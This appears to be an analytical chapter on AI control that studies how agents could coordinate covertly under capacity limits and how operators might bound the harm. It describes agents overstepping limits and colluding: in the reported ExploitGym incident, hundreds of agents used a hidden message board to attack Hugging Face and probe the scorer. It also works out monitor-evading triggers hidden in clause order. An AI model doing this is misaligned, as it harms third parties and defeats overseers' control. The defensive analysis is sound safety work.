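In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have focal points too. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One version of each question asked for a choice, another asked for a guess at a partner's choice, and a third rewarded both partners if their choices matched. Each model answered every question 30 times for each of three random orderings of the options.

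The measure was the probability that two randomly selected answers are the same. If $m_j$ of the $n$ answers chose option $j$, this coordination index is

$$CI = \sum_j \frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Multiplying it by the number of options gives a score that is about 1 for random choices and equals the number of options for perfect agreement. The averages for the version that rewarded matching were:

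| Questions and prompt | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain prompt | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, told that both partners are from the city | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, plain prompt | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, told that both partners are from the city | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

On a question with five options, a score of 2.5 means that two answers match half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for random choices. The models often agreed even when they had no partner to match. On the Amsterdam questions that asked only for a choice, the Llama models scored 2.02 and people scored 1.12.

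The models agreed especially often on a Nottingham question that offered five times of the week as answers. When told that both partners were from the city, they nearly always chose Saturday night and scored 4.74 out of 5, which means two answers matched about 95% of the time. At that level of agreement, an agent would need only about 0.2 bits on average to tell a partner which option it had chosen, compared with 2.3 bits if all five were equally likely.

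Agreement was weaker across model families. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, people coordinated clearly better than the models did on the Nottingham questions. A company that runs many copies of one model should therefore expect stronger focal points than one that uses models from different suppliers.

The models' focal points also differed from people's. Given five years to choose from, people tended to guess that a partner would choose 2000, while many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime number. An overseer who predicts by intuition where agents will converge may therefore be wrong, and would do better to ask copies of the same models. More reasoning did not help the models coordinate. One of them often gave a long justification and then chose the first option on the list. Agents can't coordinate this way if each sees the list in a different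 order, so an operator could remove the cue by shuffling the list separately for each agent.

These results come from short lists that the models could see, and agreement may be weaker on open-ended choices. Models may also agree less when communicating than when answering a questionnaire. In *Despite Instructions*, senders and receivers matched compass directions to numbers identically when asked separately, but receivers' accuracy was still well below perfect when play began.

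Focal points also become less reliable as groups grow. If each agent independently chooses Saturday night 97.4% of the time, ten agents all choose it about 77% of the time, and a hundred agents about 7%. By contrast, a trigger that every agent can read needs the same number of bits for a hundred agents as for two.

### A trigger must not fire by accident

One bit is enough to start a plan only if the receiver knows where to look for it. If the agents have agreed that the first report on Monday contains the trigger, one order of two clauses in that report can mean "start" and the other "wait". If the trigger can come at any time, the receiver has to check every message, and ordinary traffic might match the trigger by chance.

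Suppose the receiver sees a million ordinary messages, which is 50 days of the company's traffic, and the agents accept a 1% risk of a false start. If ordinary traffic matches the trigger with probability $p$ at each point, the total risk is at most a million times $p$. To keep it at 1%, the agents need

$$p \le \frac{0.01}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10^{-8}, \qquad -\log_2 p \ge 26.6$$

The trigger therefore needs about 27 bits of improbability. It still conveys only the instruction to start, but it takes up space that could have held 27 bits of other content. This requirement grows slowly, by one bit when traffic doubles and by 3.3 bits when the tolerance becomes ten times stricter.

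In text with Llama 3's entropy, 27 bits corresponds to about 40 tokens. If agents use clause order instead, the number of reports they need depends on the pattern. If innocent agents mention the open tests first in 20% of reports, twelve reports in a row with that order are improbable enough to reach 27 bits, but a monitor that counts clause orders could notice them. A pattern that keeps the usual 80:20 mix takes about 37 reports and looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know the pattern.

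Noise requires an even longer trigger. Suppose both clause orders are equally common and the receiver misreads one report in ten. A pattern of 27 reports would then arrive without an error only 6% of the time. If the agents use 70 reports and allow up to 11 mismatches, the trigger is recognized about 96% of the time, and the risk of a false start stays below 1%.

### When messages can get lost

Some plans turn out badly for an agent that acts alone, perhaps because it would be caught. Each agent then wants to be sure that the other will act too. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) that no number of messages can provide this certainty if any message might get lost.

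Their main example is two generals who will win only if they attack together, and who communicate by messengers the enemy may capture. The first general proposes to attack at dawn but doesn't know whether the proposal arrived. The second confirms it but doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, and so on.

Suppose some exchange of messages did guarantee a joint attack, and take the shortest one that works. The general who sent the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he attacks either way. The other general must then attack even if the message gets lost, because otherwise the first would attack alone. The last message was therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the shortest exchange. The only exception is an exchange with no messages, but the generals would not attack without communicating.

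The generals lack common knowledge, which would mean that both know the plan, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that coming close to common knowledge may not be enough. In his game, only one player learns whether a joint action would be worthwhile. If it would, the players' computers send confirmations back and forth until one gets lost, which happens with a small probability each time. A player who gets no reply to the latest message knows that either the message or the reply was lost, and that the message is slightly more likely to have been. The same doubt arises in every round. If a player loses more by acting alone than they gain by acting together, and the informed player never acts when the action would not be worthwhile, then in the only equilibrium neither player ever acts, however many confirmations get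 through.

This result protects a defender less than it seems to. Rubinstein himself found it hard to imagine that a real player would still hold back after 17 messages. An agent that accepts some risk can act on much weaker evidence. If it would lose nine times as much by acting alone as it would gain from success, it needs to be 90% sure that the other agent will act. If the sender sends three copies of a trigger and each independently has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance that none arrives is 0.1%. The result also doesn't apply if the receiver can do the damage alone, because the two agents then don't have to act together.

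### Plans that have to change

A fixed plan has to be sent only once, but a plan that depends on changing conditions requires more bits for as long as it runs. Suppose the sender can see which of four next steps is best each hour and the receiver can't. If all four are equally likely to be best, the sender has to pass on 2 bits per hour, or 1,440 bits over 30 days, which is more than it would take to send a new 200-word plan.

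Predictable conditions reduce this total. If the usual step is right in 95% of hours and the other three are equally likely in the remaining hours, the choice takes 0.37 bits per hour, or about 263 bits over the month. If both agents can see the conditions, the choice takes no bits.

The information may also have to flow in both directions. If the sender's next instruction depends on whether the last step worked, the receiver has to report the result, which takes up to one bit for a yes or no. An operator who closes the return path can therefore disrupt plans that depend on feedback, but not a fixed plan that needs only a trigger.

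### Recognising an expected message

The table at the start of this section assumes that the receiver has to work out which of many messages the sender chose. Sometimes it only has to check whether the message is one it already has in mind. According to *Deterministic identification over channels with finite output* (2024), JáJá first studied this easier task, and Ahlswede and Dueck then worked out how much easier it is. With $n$ uses of a channel of capacity $C$, the approximate numbers of possible messages are

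$$2^{nC} \text{ for reading} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2^{2^{nC}} \text{ for recognition}$$

For $nC = 10$, these formulas give 1,024 and a 309-digit number, but both describe what long codes can achieve and are not exact counts for short ones.

Recognizing a message takes few bits because the code assigns each message a large group of signals instead of a single one. The sender picks a signal at random from the right group, and the receiver checks whether it belongs to the group for the expected message. *Zero-entropy encoders and simultaneous decoders in identification via quantum channels* (2024) gives the main idea of the proof: a finite set contains an exponential number of groups that overlap very little. *Converse Techniques for Identification via Channels* (2024) explains that this overlap creates a second type of error, in which the receiver accepts the wrong message.

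Suppose the receiver has guessed a 1,200-bit plan and the sender wants to confirm the guess. The sender splits the plan into 75 numbers of 16 bits each and uses them as the coefficients of a polynomial. It then picks one of 65,536 points at random and sends the point and the polynomial's value there, 32 bits in total. Two different plans give the same value at no more than 74 points, so the receiver accepts a wrong plan at most 0.11% of the time. By the same method, 128 bits can confirm that the receiver has the right terabyte of weights, with an error rate below one in a hundred million.

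Recognition doesn't give the receiver a plan it couldn't think of, or weights it doesn't have. It also saves few bits when the list of plans is short, because choosing one of 1,000 takes only 10 bits anyway. If the receiver checks a million messages for the one it expects, the false-alarm calculation still gives about 27 bits.

### The Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case of coordination on a much larger scale. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which agents must break into software through a specified flaw. The agents should have had no contact with one another. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages.

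By July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned board. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

The board was a covert channel in the wide sense, because nobody had intended the package store to carry messages. But most messages were in readable English abbreviations, and the agents had little reason to save bits. METR counted about 63,000 text messages, which would total nearly 10 million bits if they averaged 150 characters at one bit per character. The agents also posted about 6,000 files in roughly a million pieces, which would add about a billion bits if the two pieces the investigators print are typical.

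These totals measure what the agents sent, which may be far more than the attack needed. One leading agent complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and the agents apparently invented personal mailboxes twice. METR also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The totals are therefore weak evidence of whether a limit of, say, 1,000 bits would have prevented the attack.

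The incident shows how much agents can leave unsaid. The first message on the main board was 47 characters long and asked for ideas about a task whose flaw had "no consumer". It looked hard to understand without more context, but the investigators often saw agents grasp such messages immediately. The investigators suggest that the agents shared context implicitly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

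A group of agents with a common goal can respond quickly to news. Once one agent had confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. One bit could in principle have conveyed that the method worked. But the agents also needed the method itself and working credentials, which took more bits to send and had not been shared in advance.

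False alarms and missing replies caused problems here too. Some agents set up automatic signals to report when the scoring program read a file, then set them off by accident and had to apologise to the others. Another agent posted under the wrong name and triggered an action that nobody wanted. In response, agents began signing messages with 512-bit cryptographic signatures. A signed "go" therefore used hundreds of bits to convey one bit, because it had to resist deliberate forgery as well as accidents. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for a veto, and took the silence as permission. It couldn't know whether the others agreed or had not read the message.

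### Messages needed at three rates

The number of messages agents need depends on how many bits each message can carry. The table below uses three rates from earlier sections. The lowest is 1.88 bits per message, the minimum that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents passed under a monitor. The middle rate is 6 bits per message, based on a 300-token message and the limit of 0.02 bits per token for a model that a trusted server reruns. The highest is 222.8 bits per message, the ceiling for the 300-token example message without any defences.

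| What the receiver has to learn | Bits | Messages at 1.88 bits | Messages at 6 bits | Messages at 222.8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start or wait, at an agreed point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An hour within 30 days | 9.5 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| One of 1,000 known plans | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Start, at any point in a million messages | 27 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| That trigger, plus the hour and the plan | 46.5 | 25 | 8 | 1 |
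| A new plan of 200 words | 1,200 | 639 | 200 | 6 |
| A terabyte of model weights | 8 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 36 billion |

At all three rates, a single 40-message episode can carry a trigger together with a choice of hour and plan. Sending a new plan takes 16 episodes at the lowest rate, so wiping the receiver's memory after every episode would block it unless the receiver can store notes elsewhere. Sending the weights would take about 4,900 years at 20,000 messages a day, even at the ceiling rate.

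The small numbers in the table are less exact than they look. The Sol agents needed many rounds to develop their code, and it covered only four findings. To pass on an hour, they would also have to agree on how to combine several messages into one number, which those games did not test. Even then, the receiver would read six messages in a row correctly only about 93% of the time. The 6-bit rate is an average limit and doesn't cover codes the model has learned, so agents with such a code might need fewer messages than that column shows.

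## Does limiting the bits limit the harm?

A limit of a few bits per message blocks the theft of a model's weights but lets a trigger through. Whether the limit is good enough depends on how much damage a few bits can do. The US military faced the same question in the 1980s, when it had to decide how slow a covert channel must be to be acceptable on a computer with classified data.

### The Orange Book thresholds

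*A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), usually called the Orange Book, treated a rate above 100 bits per second as high because many terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It would be odd to call a system secure if it could leak data as fast as a terminal normally displayed it. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most applications, because many were so deeply built into a system that slowing them further would cost too much. Wherever possible, the system also had to be able to record the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators could detect serious leaks and respond.

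If every message carried 1.88 bits, the rate that pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached, the company with 20,000 messages a day would leak 37,600 bits a day, enough for 293 encryption keys of 128 bits. By the standards above, it would still have little to worry about, because all its traffic together would leak only 0.44 bits per second.

The reasons for the thresholds concern terminals, costs and record-keeping, not the value of the data. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) says the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second "are not justified based on any specific policy". It recommends setting limits for each application and gives two examples with very different results.

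In one example, a system holds up to 10,000 satellite images of about 2 million bits each. A channel of 10,000 bits per second needs over three minutes per image, so after an hour it has leaked less than 0.2% of the collection. The guide considers this threat negligible, partly because an audit would probably detect a channel that ran for that long. In the other example, the system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay in use for eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second leaks a key in under 11 minutes, so the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second, one five-millionth of the rate it tolerates in the first example. At that limit, a whole key takes at least eight hours to leak.

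Even 0.002 bits per second is too fast to keep the keys safe, because an attacker doesn't need the channel to leak the whole key. After seven hours, it has leaked 50 of the 64 bits. Only 16,384 possible keys remain, and the attacker has an hour to try them.

### When the message is short

Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, objected to relying on rates at all. They had designed the Pump a year earlier. Their example is a channel that takes one tick of a clock to send its first bit, two ticks for the second, four for the third, and so on. Sending $n$ bits takes $2^n - 1$ ticks, so the capacity per tick is

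$$\lim_{n\to\infty} \frac{n}{2^n - 1} = 0$$

A channel with zero capacity can still deliver a short message, because capacity describes what a channel can do in the long run, and a short message may end long before that. One such channel delivers its first four bits without error in 15 ticks. Another transmits 100 bits in the first tick and only noise afterwards.

Moskowitz and Kang proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. With it, the operator specifies whether to tolerate a hidden message of $n$ bits, sent within a time $\tau$, with a given percentage of it arriving correctly. They gave no values, since these depend on how sensitive the information is. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* later similarly distinguished systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only a fast, continuous leak can. The encryption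 keys are an example of the first kind and the satellite images of the second.

Counting the possible messages gives a limit for each episode, so it avoids the problem with long-run rates. The four bits in 15 ticks would count as 16 possible messages. But the operator still has to decide how many bits are too many, which depends on what the sender would use them for.

### The strategic confinement argument

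Schroeder de Witt argues that a capable sender will use them for whatever does the most damage. His argument has four premises:

1. The overseer can reduce the channel's capacity but can't reduce it to zero without making the agents useless.
2. The confidential data contains a short fact that matters far more than the rest, such as whether someone has a particular diagnosis or is likely to default on a loan.
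3. Both agents recognize this fact as the important one, because they have much the same knowledge of the world.
4. The sender is strategic, meaning that it chooses what to send according to the consequences.

If all four hold, the sender only has to send the answer and doesn't have to tell the receiver which fact it is revealing. For a yes/no fact, this takes one bit. Suppose a medical record contains 10,000 bits and one of them gives the diagnosis. With the same one-bit capacity, a faulty program that leaks a bit at random will reveal the diagnosis one time in 10,000, while a strategic sender will reveal it every time.

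Schroeder de Witt accepts the obvious objection that this is only compression, and that information theory has always allowed a shared codebook. His concern is that the sender chooses what to keep by how much harm it will do, while ordinary limits on leakage apply equally to all bits. He also acknowledges that information-flow researchers already measure leaks by their value to an attacker. In their work, however, the analyst usually decides in advance what the attacker values.

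According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm if any of three conditions holds. Each is hard to establish for language-model agents, or protects less than it seems to.

It is reasonable to assume that the sender is not strategic when it is an ordinary program, which doesn't select a credit score over any other part of a record. That assumption is hard to show for a model that can reason about the consequences of its messages.

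**The agents have too little in common for the harmful fact to stand out to both.** The sender then has to say which fact it means. Picking one of 1,000 yes/no facts takes 10 bits and giving the answer takes one more, so this condition protects against a channel limited to one bit but not against one limited to 11.

**The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact.** A yes/no fact with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit, so a total capacity of 0.53 bits would meet this condition. But the clause-order report with 10% misreadings has that capacity, and it lets the receiver name the fact correctly 90% of the time. Elsewhere in the same paper, Schroeder de Witt writes that the channel must carry almost no information about the fact. This stricter standard is safer to use.

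Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual, and he reports no experiments of his own. He cites evidence that models can hide messages and that they tend to make the same choices in coordination games, including the work by Aharon and colleagues. This evidence makes the premises plausible, but picking Saturday night from a list of five times is very different from picking the same damaging fact out of a confidential file. *Despite Instructions* doesn't test this either, because the experimenters chose the secret and the receiver knew what it had to guess.

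### A limit on what the bits are worth

A mathematical result also limits how much a strategic sender can achieve. *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) describes the receiver's interests by a gain function $g(w,x)$, the value of taking action $w$ when the secret is $x$. The receiver might gain from guessing the whole secret, part of it, something close to it, or a single property such as the diagnosis.

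Let $\pi_x$ be the probability that the receiver gives to secret $x$ before it reads anything. If it picks its best action, its expected gain is

$$V = \max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, g(w,x)$$

After a message, the receiver updates the probabilities and picks again. Let $V'$ be its expected gain then, averaged over all the messages it might receive. Let $C$ be the one-guess capacity, which is the highest one-guess leakage the channel allows for any starting probabilities. If no gain is negative, then

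$$V' \le 2^{C}\, V$$

The proof is short. If $p(m \mid x)$ is the probability that the sender sends message $m$ when the secret is $x$, that message contributes

$$\max_w \sum_x \pi_x\, p(m \mid x)\, g(w,x)$$

to $V'$. Replacing $p(m \mid x)$ with its highest value for any secret can't lower this sum, because no gain is negative. What remains is that highest value multiplied by $V$. Adding up the messages gives

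$$V' \le \Big(\sum_m \max_x p(m \mid x)\Big) V$$

and the base-2 logarithm of the bracket is the one-guess capacity. No probability is greater than 1, so the bracket can't exceed the number of different messages. An operator who has proved that the receiver can see at most eight different messages therefore knows that they multiply its expected gain by at most eight.

The channel's capacity limits the leak even if the operator doesn't know what the receiver wants or what it knew beforehand. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues call this result the "Miracle Theorem" in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014). They also show that the limit holds when the receiver is interested in something else that it knows to be connected with the secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) develops related measures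 for an attacker who wants to guess some function of the secret. These measures also suit a sender that picks out one damaging fact.

### Why the theorem and the argument are both right

The theorem applies to strategic senders too, because one of the possible gain functions counts only the most damaging fact. An example from the 2014 paper helps show what strategy can add. A system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users, and a message reveals the password of one user chosen at random. An attacker who needs only one password, no matter whose, has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it before the message and is certain of it afterwards. For an attacker who needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance also rises by a factor of 1,024, but only from $2^{-10000}$ to $2^{-9990}$, which is still practically zero.

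Now suppose the attacker needs the administrator's password. The random message raises the chance of guessing it from about 0.1% to 0.2%, because that message usually reveals someone else's password. A strategic sender would always send the administrator's password, which also takes 10 bits, raising the chance to 100%. Choosing the message strategically can therefore raise the chance to the theorem's limit, but not above it.

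The limit is on a factor, though, so the final result depends on where the receiver starts. This table shows the highest possible chance of a correct guess after a leak of a given size:

| Chance without a message | 1 bit | 5 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002% | 0.003% | 0.1% | 100% |

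One bit can turn an even chance of guessing a secret into a certainty, but it only raises a chance of 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Ten bits are enough to make the second guess certain too. Schroeder de Witt's examples are mostly yes/no facts, which belong near the top of the table. His conclusion is right for them but doesn't carry over to secrets the receiver has almost no chance of guessing.

### Penalties and rare disasters

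The condition that no gain is negative excludes some realistic cases. Suppose an action has an even chance of success, and the receiver gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 9 if it fails, perhaps because it gets caught. Without a message, the receiver does best to do nothing, so its expected gain is zero. If one bit reveals whether the action will succeed, the receiver acts only when it will, and its expected gain rises to 0.5. A bound that multiplies the gain without a message by some factor fails here, because any multiple of zero is zero.

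A defender can get around this by using harm to the company as the gain function, because doing nothing causes no harm and the values are never negative. But $V$ is then the harm caused by a reckless receiver, which acts without worrying about getting caught. If a successful action does 1 unit of harm, the reckless receiver already causes 0.5 on average, so the real receiver's harm can rise from zero to 0.5 without violating the theorem. The theorem may therefore give little reassurance about agents held back mainly by the risk of failure.

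The theorem also limits only the average chance of a correct guess over all messages. With 1,000 equally likely secrets, the sender could reserve one of its two signals for secret number 17. The average chance is then 2 in 1,000, as the table allows, but whenever the secret is number 17, the receiver knows it. An operator who can't tolerate even one such case needs a low starting risk as well as a small leak.

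### How large a bit budget can be

The theorem can be turned around to calculate how many bits an operator can allow. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely secrets, the receiver can try $k$ of them, and the operator will accept a probability of at most $q$ that one of the tries succeeds. Without a message, the chance is $k/N$, so the budget is

$$C \le \log_2 \frac{qN}{k}$$

| Secret | Tries | Accepted risk | Budget |
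|---|---|---|---|
| 128-bit key | 1 billion | 1 in a million | 78 bits |
| 20-bit access code | 3 | 1% | 11.8 bits |
| One of 1,000 plans | 1 | 10% | 6.6 bits |
| One hour within 30 days | 1 | 10% | 6.2 bits |
| Yes/no fact with even odds | 1 | 60% | 0.26 bits |

A realistic bit budget can protect the key. If each message can take only three forms, an episode of 40 messages carries at most 63 bits. With four forms it carries up to 80, which is slightly over the budget. The yes/no fact can't practically be protected this way, because a single message with two forms is enough to reveal it. Noise could lower the capacity of each message to 0.26 bits, but the sender could repeat the answer until the receiver was sure. For such facts, Schroeder de Witt is right that the operator would have to remove the channel, not just reduce its capacity.

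A budget has to cover the whole time a secret stays useful, not just one episode. At three forms per message, a receiver that keeps its memory could have received more bits than the key's budget by the 50th message, early in the second episode. The company can prevent this by wiping the receiver's memory after every episode or by replacing the key. With the 64-bit keys from the 1993 guide, the same number of tries and the same accepted risk would allow only 14 bits in eight hours, or about 0.0005 bits per second, a quarter of the rate the guide suggested.

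Replacing secrets doesn't help much against two agents that work together for years, because the sender can use each bit to leak whatever is most damaging that day. A limit of one bit a day allows 365 damaging yes/no answers a year.

Triggers are harder to classify. Suppose a safeguard's failure would do damage in only one of the next 720 hours, and only the sender knows which. If the sender can signal "now" in any hour, the receiver's chance of acting at the right time rises from 1 in 720 to certainty. The signal carries about 9.5 bits, even though it looks like one, because it can arrive in any of 720 hours. If the operator limited the whole month's traffic to two possible outcomes, the chance could rise only to 2 in 720, or about 0.3%. A small budget can therefore protect against an action that does damage only at a particular time, provided that the operator counts silence and timing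 as part of the message. A plan that would do the same damage at any time needs no signal, so even a budget of zero bits gives no protection against it.

### Limiting bits or limiting actions

The best argument for limiting capacity is that a proven limit covers every gain function, so the operator doesn't have to predict what the agents will try to do. A limit also works well when the harm is spread over many bits, as with satellite images or model weights, and Schroeder de Witt agrees that the traditional reasoning often holds in such cases. With low capacity, a long plan also takes many messages, which gives the overseer more time to notice it.

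Schroeder de Witt nevertheless recommends that designers ask which joint actions the agents could still carry out, however little they can communicate, and limit the worst consequences. The theorem gives a simple way to combine the two approaches. If $g$ measures harm and no action available to the receiver can do more than $h$, the expected harm after a message is at most

$$\min(2^{C}V,\; h)$$

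Suppose that attacking the right target would cost the company \$1 million and attacking any other target would cost nothing. The company could also restrict what the receiver can do, so that no action costs more than \$10,000. The table shows the highest expected loss for two versions of the problem, one with 1,000 equally likely targets and one with two:

| Targets | Most that one action can cost | No message | 3 bits | 10 bits |
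|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 | \$8,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | \$10,000 | \$10 | \$80 | \$10,000 |
| 2 | \$1,000,000 | \$500,000 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| 2 | \$10,000 | \$5,000 | \$10,000 | \$10,000 |

Cutting the leak from ten bits to three lowers the loss by a factor of 125 when there are 1,000 targets, but not at all when there are two. Restricting the receiver's actions lowers the loss by a factor of 100 in every column.

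Such restrictions can be ordinary. A system could keep a safeguard on while another system is down for repairs, whatever two agents have told each other. The company that wants to keep its audit result from a contractor could fix a narrow price range before negotiations begin, so an agent that learns the result can't change the price much.

But someone has to work out in advance which actions are dangerous, and agents may be able to combine several harmless ones. Restrictions also make agents less useful, since a \$10,000 spending limit blocks a legitimate \$20,000 purchase. An alternative is to watch for the effects of coordination, but Schroeder de Witt notes that this works only if the effects become visible in time to prevent the harm.

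Schroeder de Witt expects capacity limits to become less effective as models improve. Better models help an overseer monitor and reduce channels, but he argues that they help the agents more, because the agents can do more with the remaining bits. The theorem limits this effect, since greater ability cannot raise the factor $2^C$. A more capable receiver may still need fewer bits, because it can work out more by itself and so starts with a better chance of success. If it can narrow 1,000 targets down to ten, it needs a leak of only about 3.3 bits to identify the right one, instead of about 10.

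Limiting actions does little when the disclosure itself is the harm. Once the receiver has passed on someone's diagnosis, there may be no later action to block. One bit is enough to reveal it, so a bit budget doesn't help either. The company can avoid this risk by not giving the sender the diagnosis, if the sender can do its job without it.
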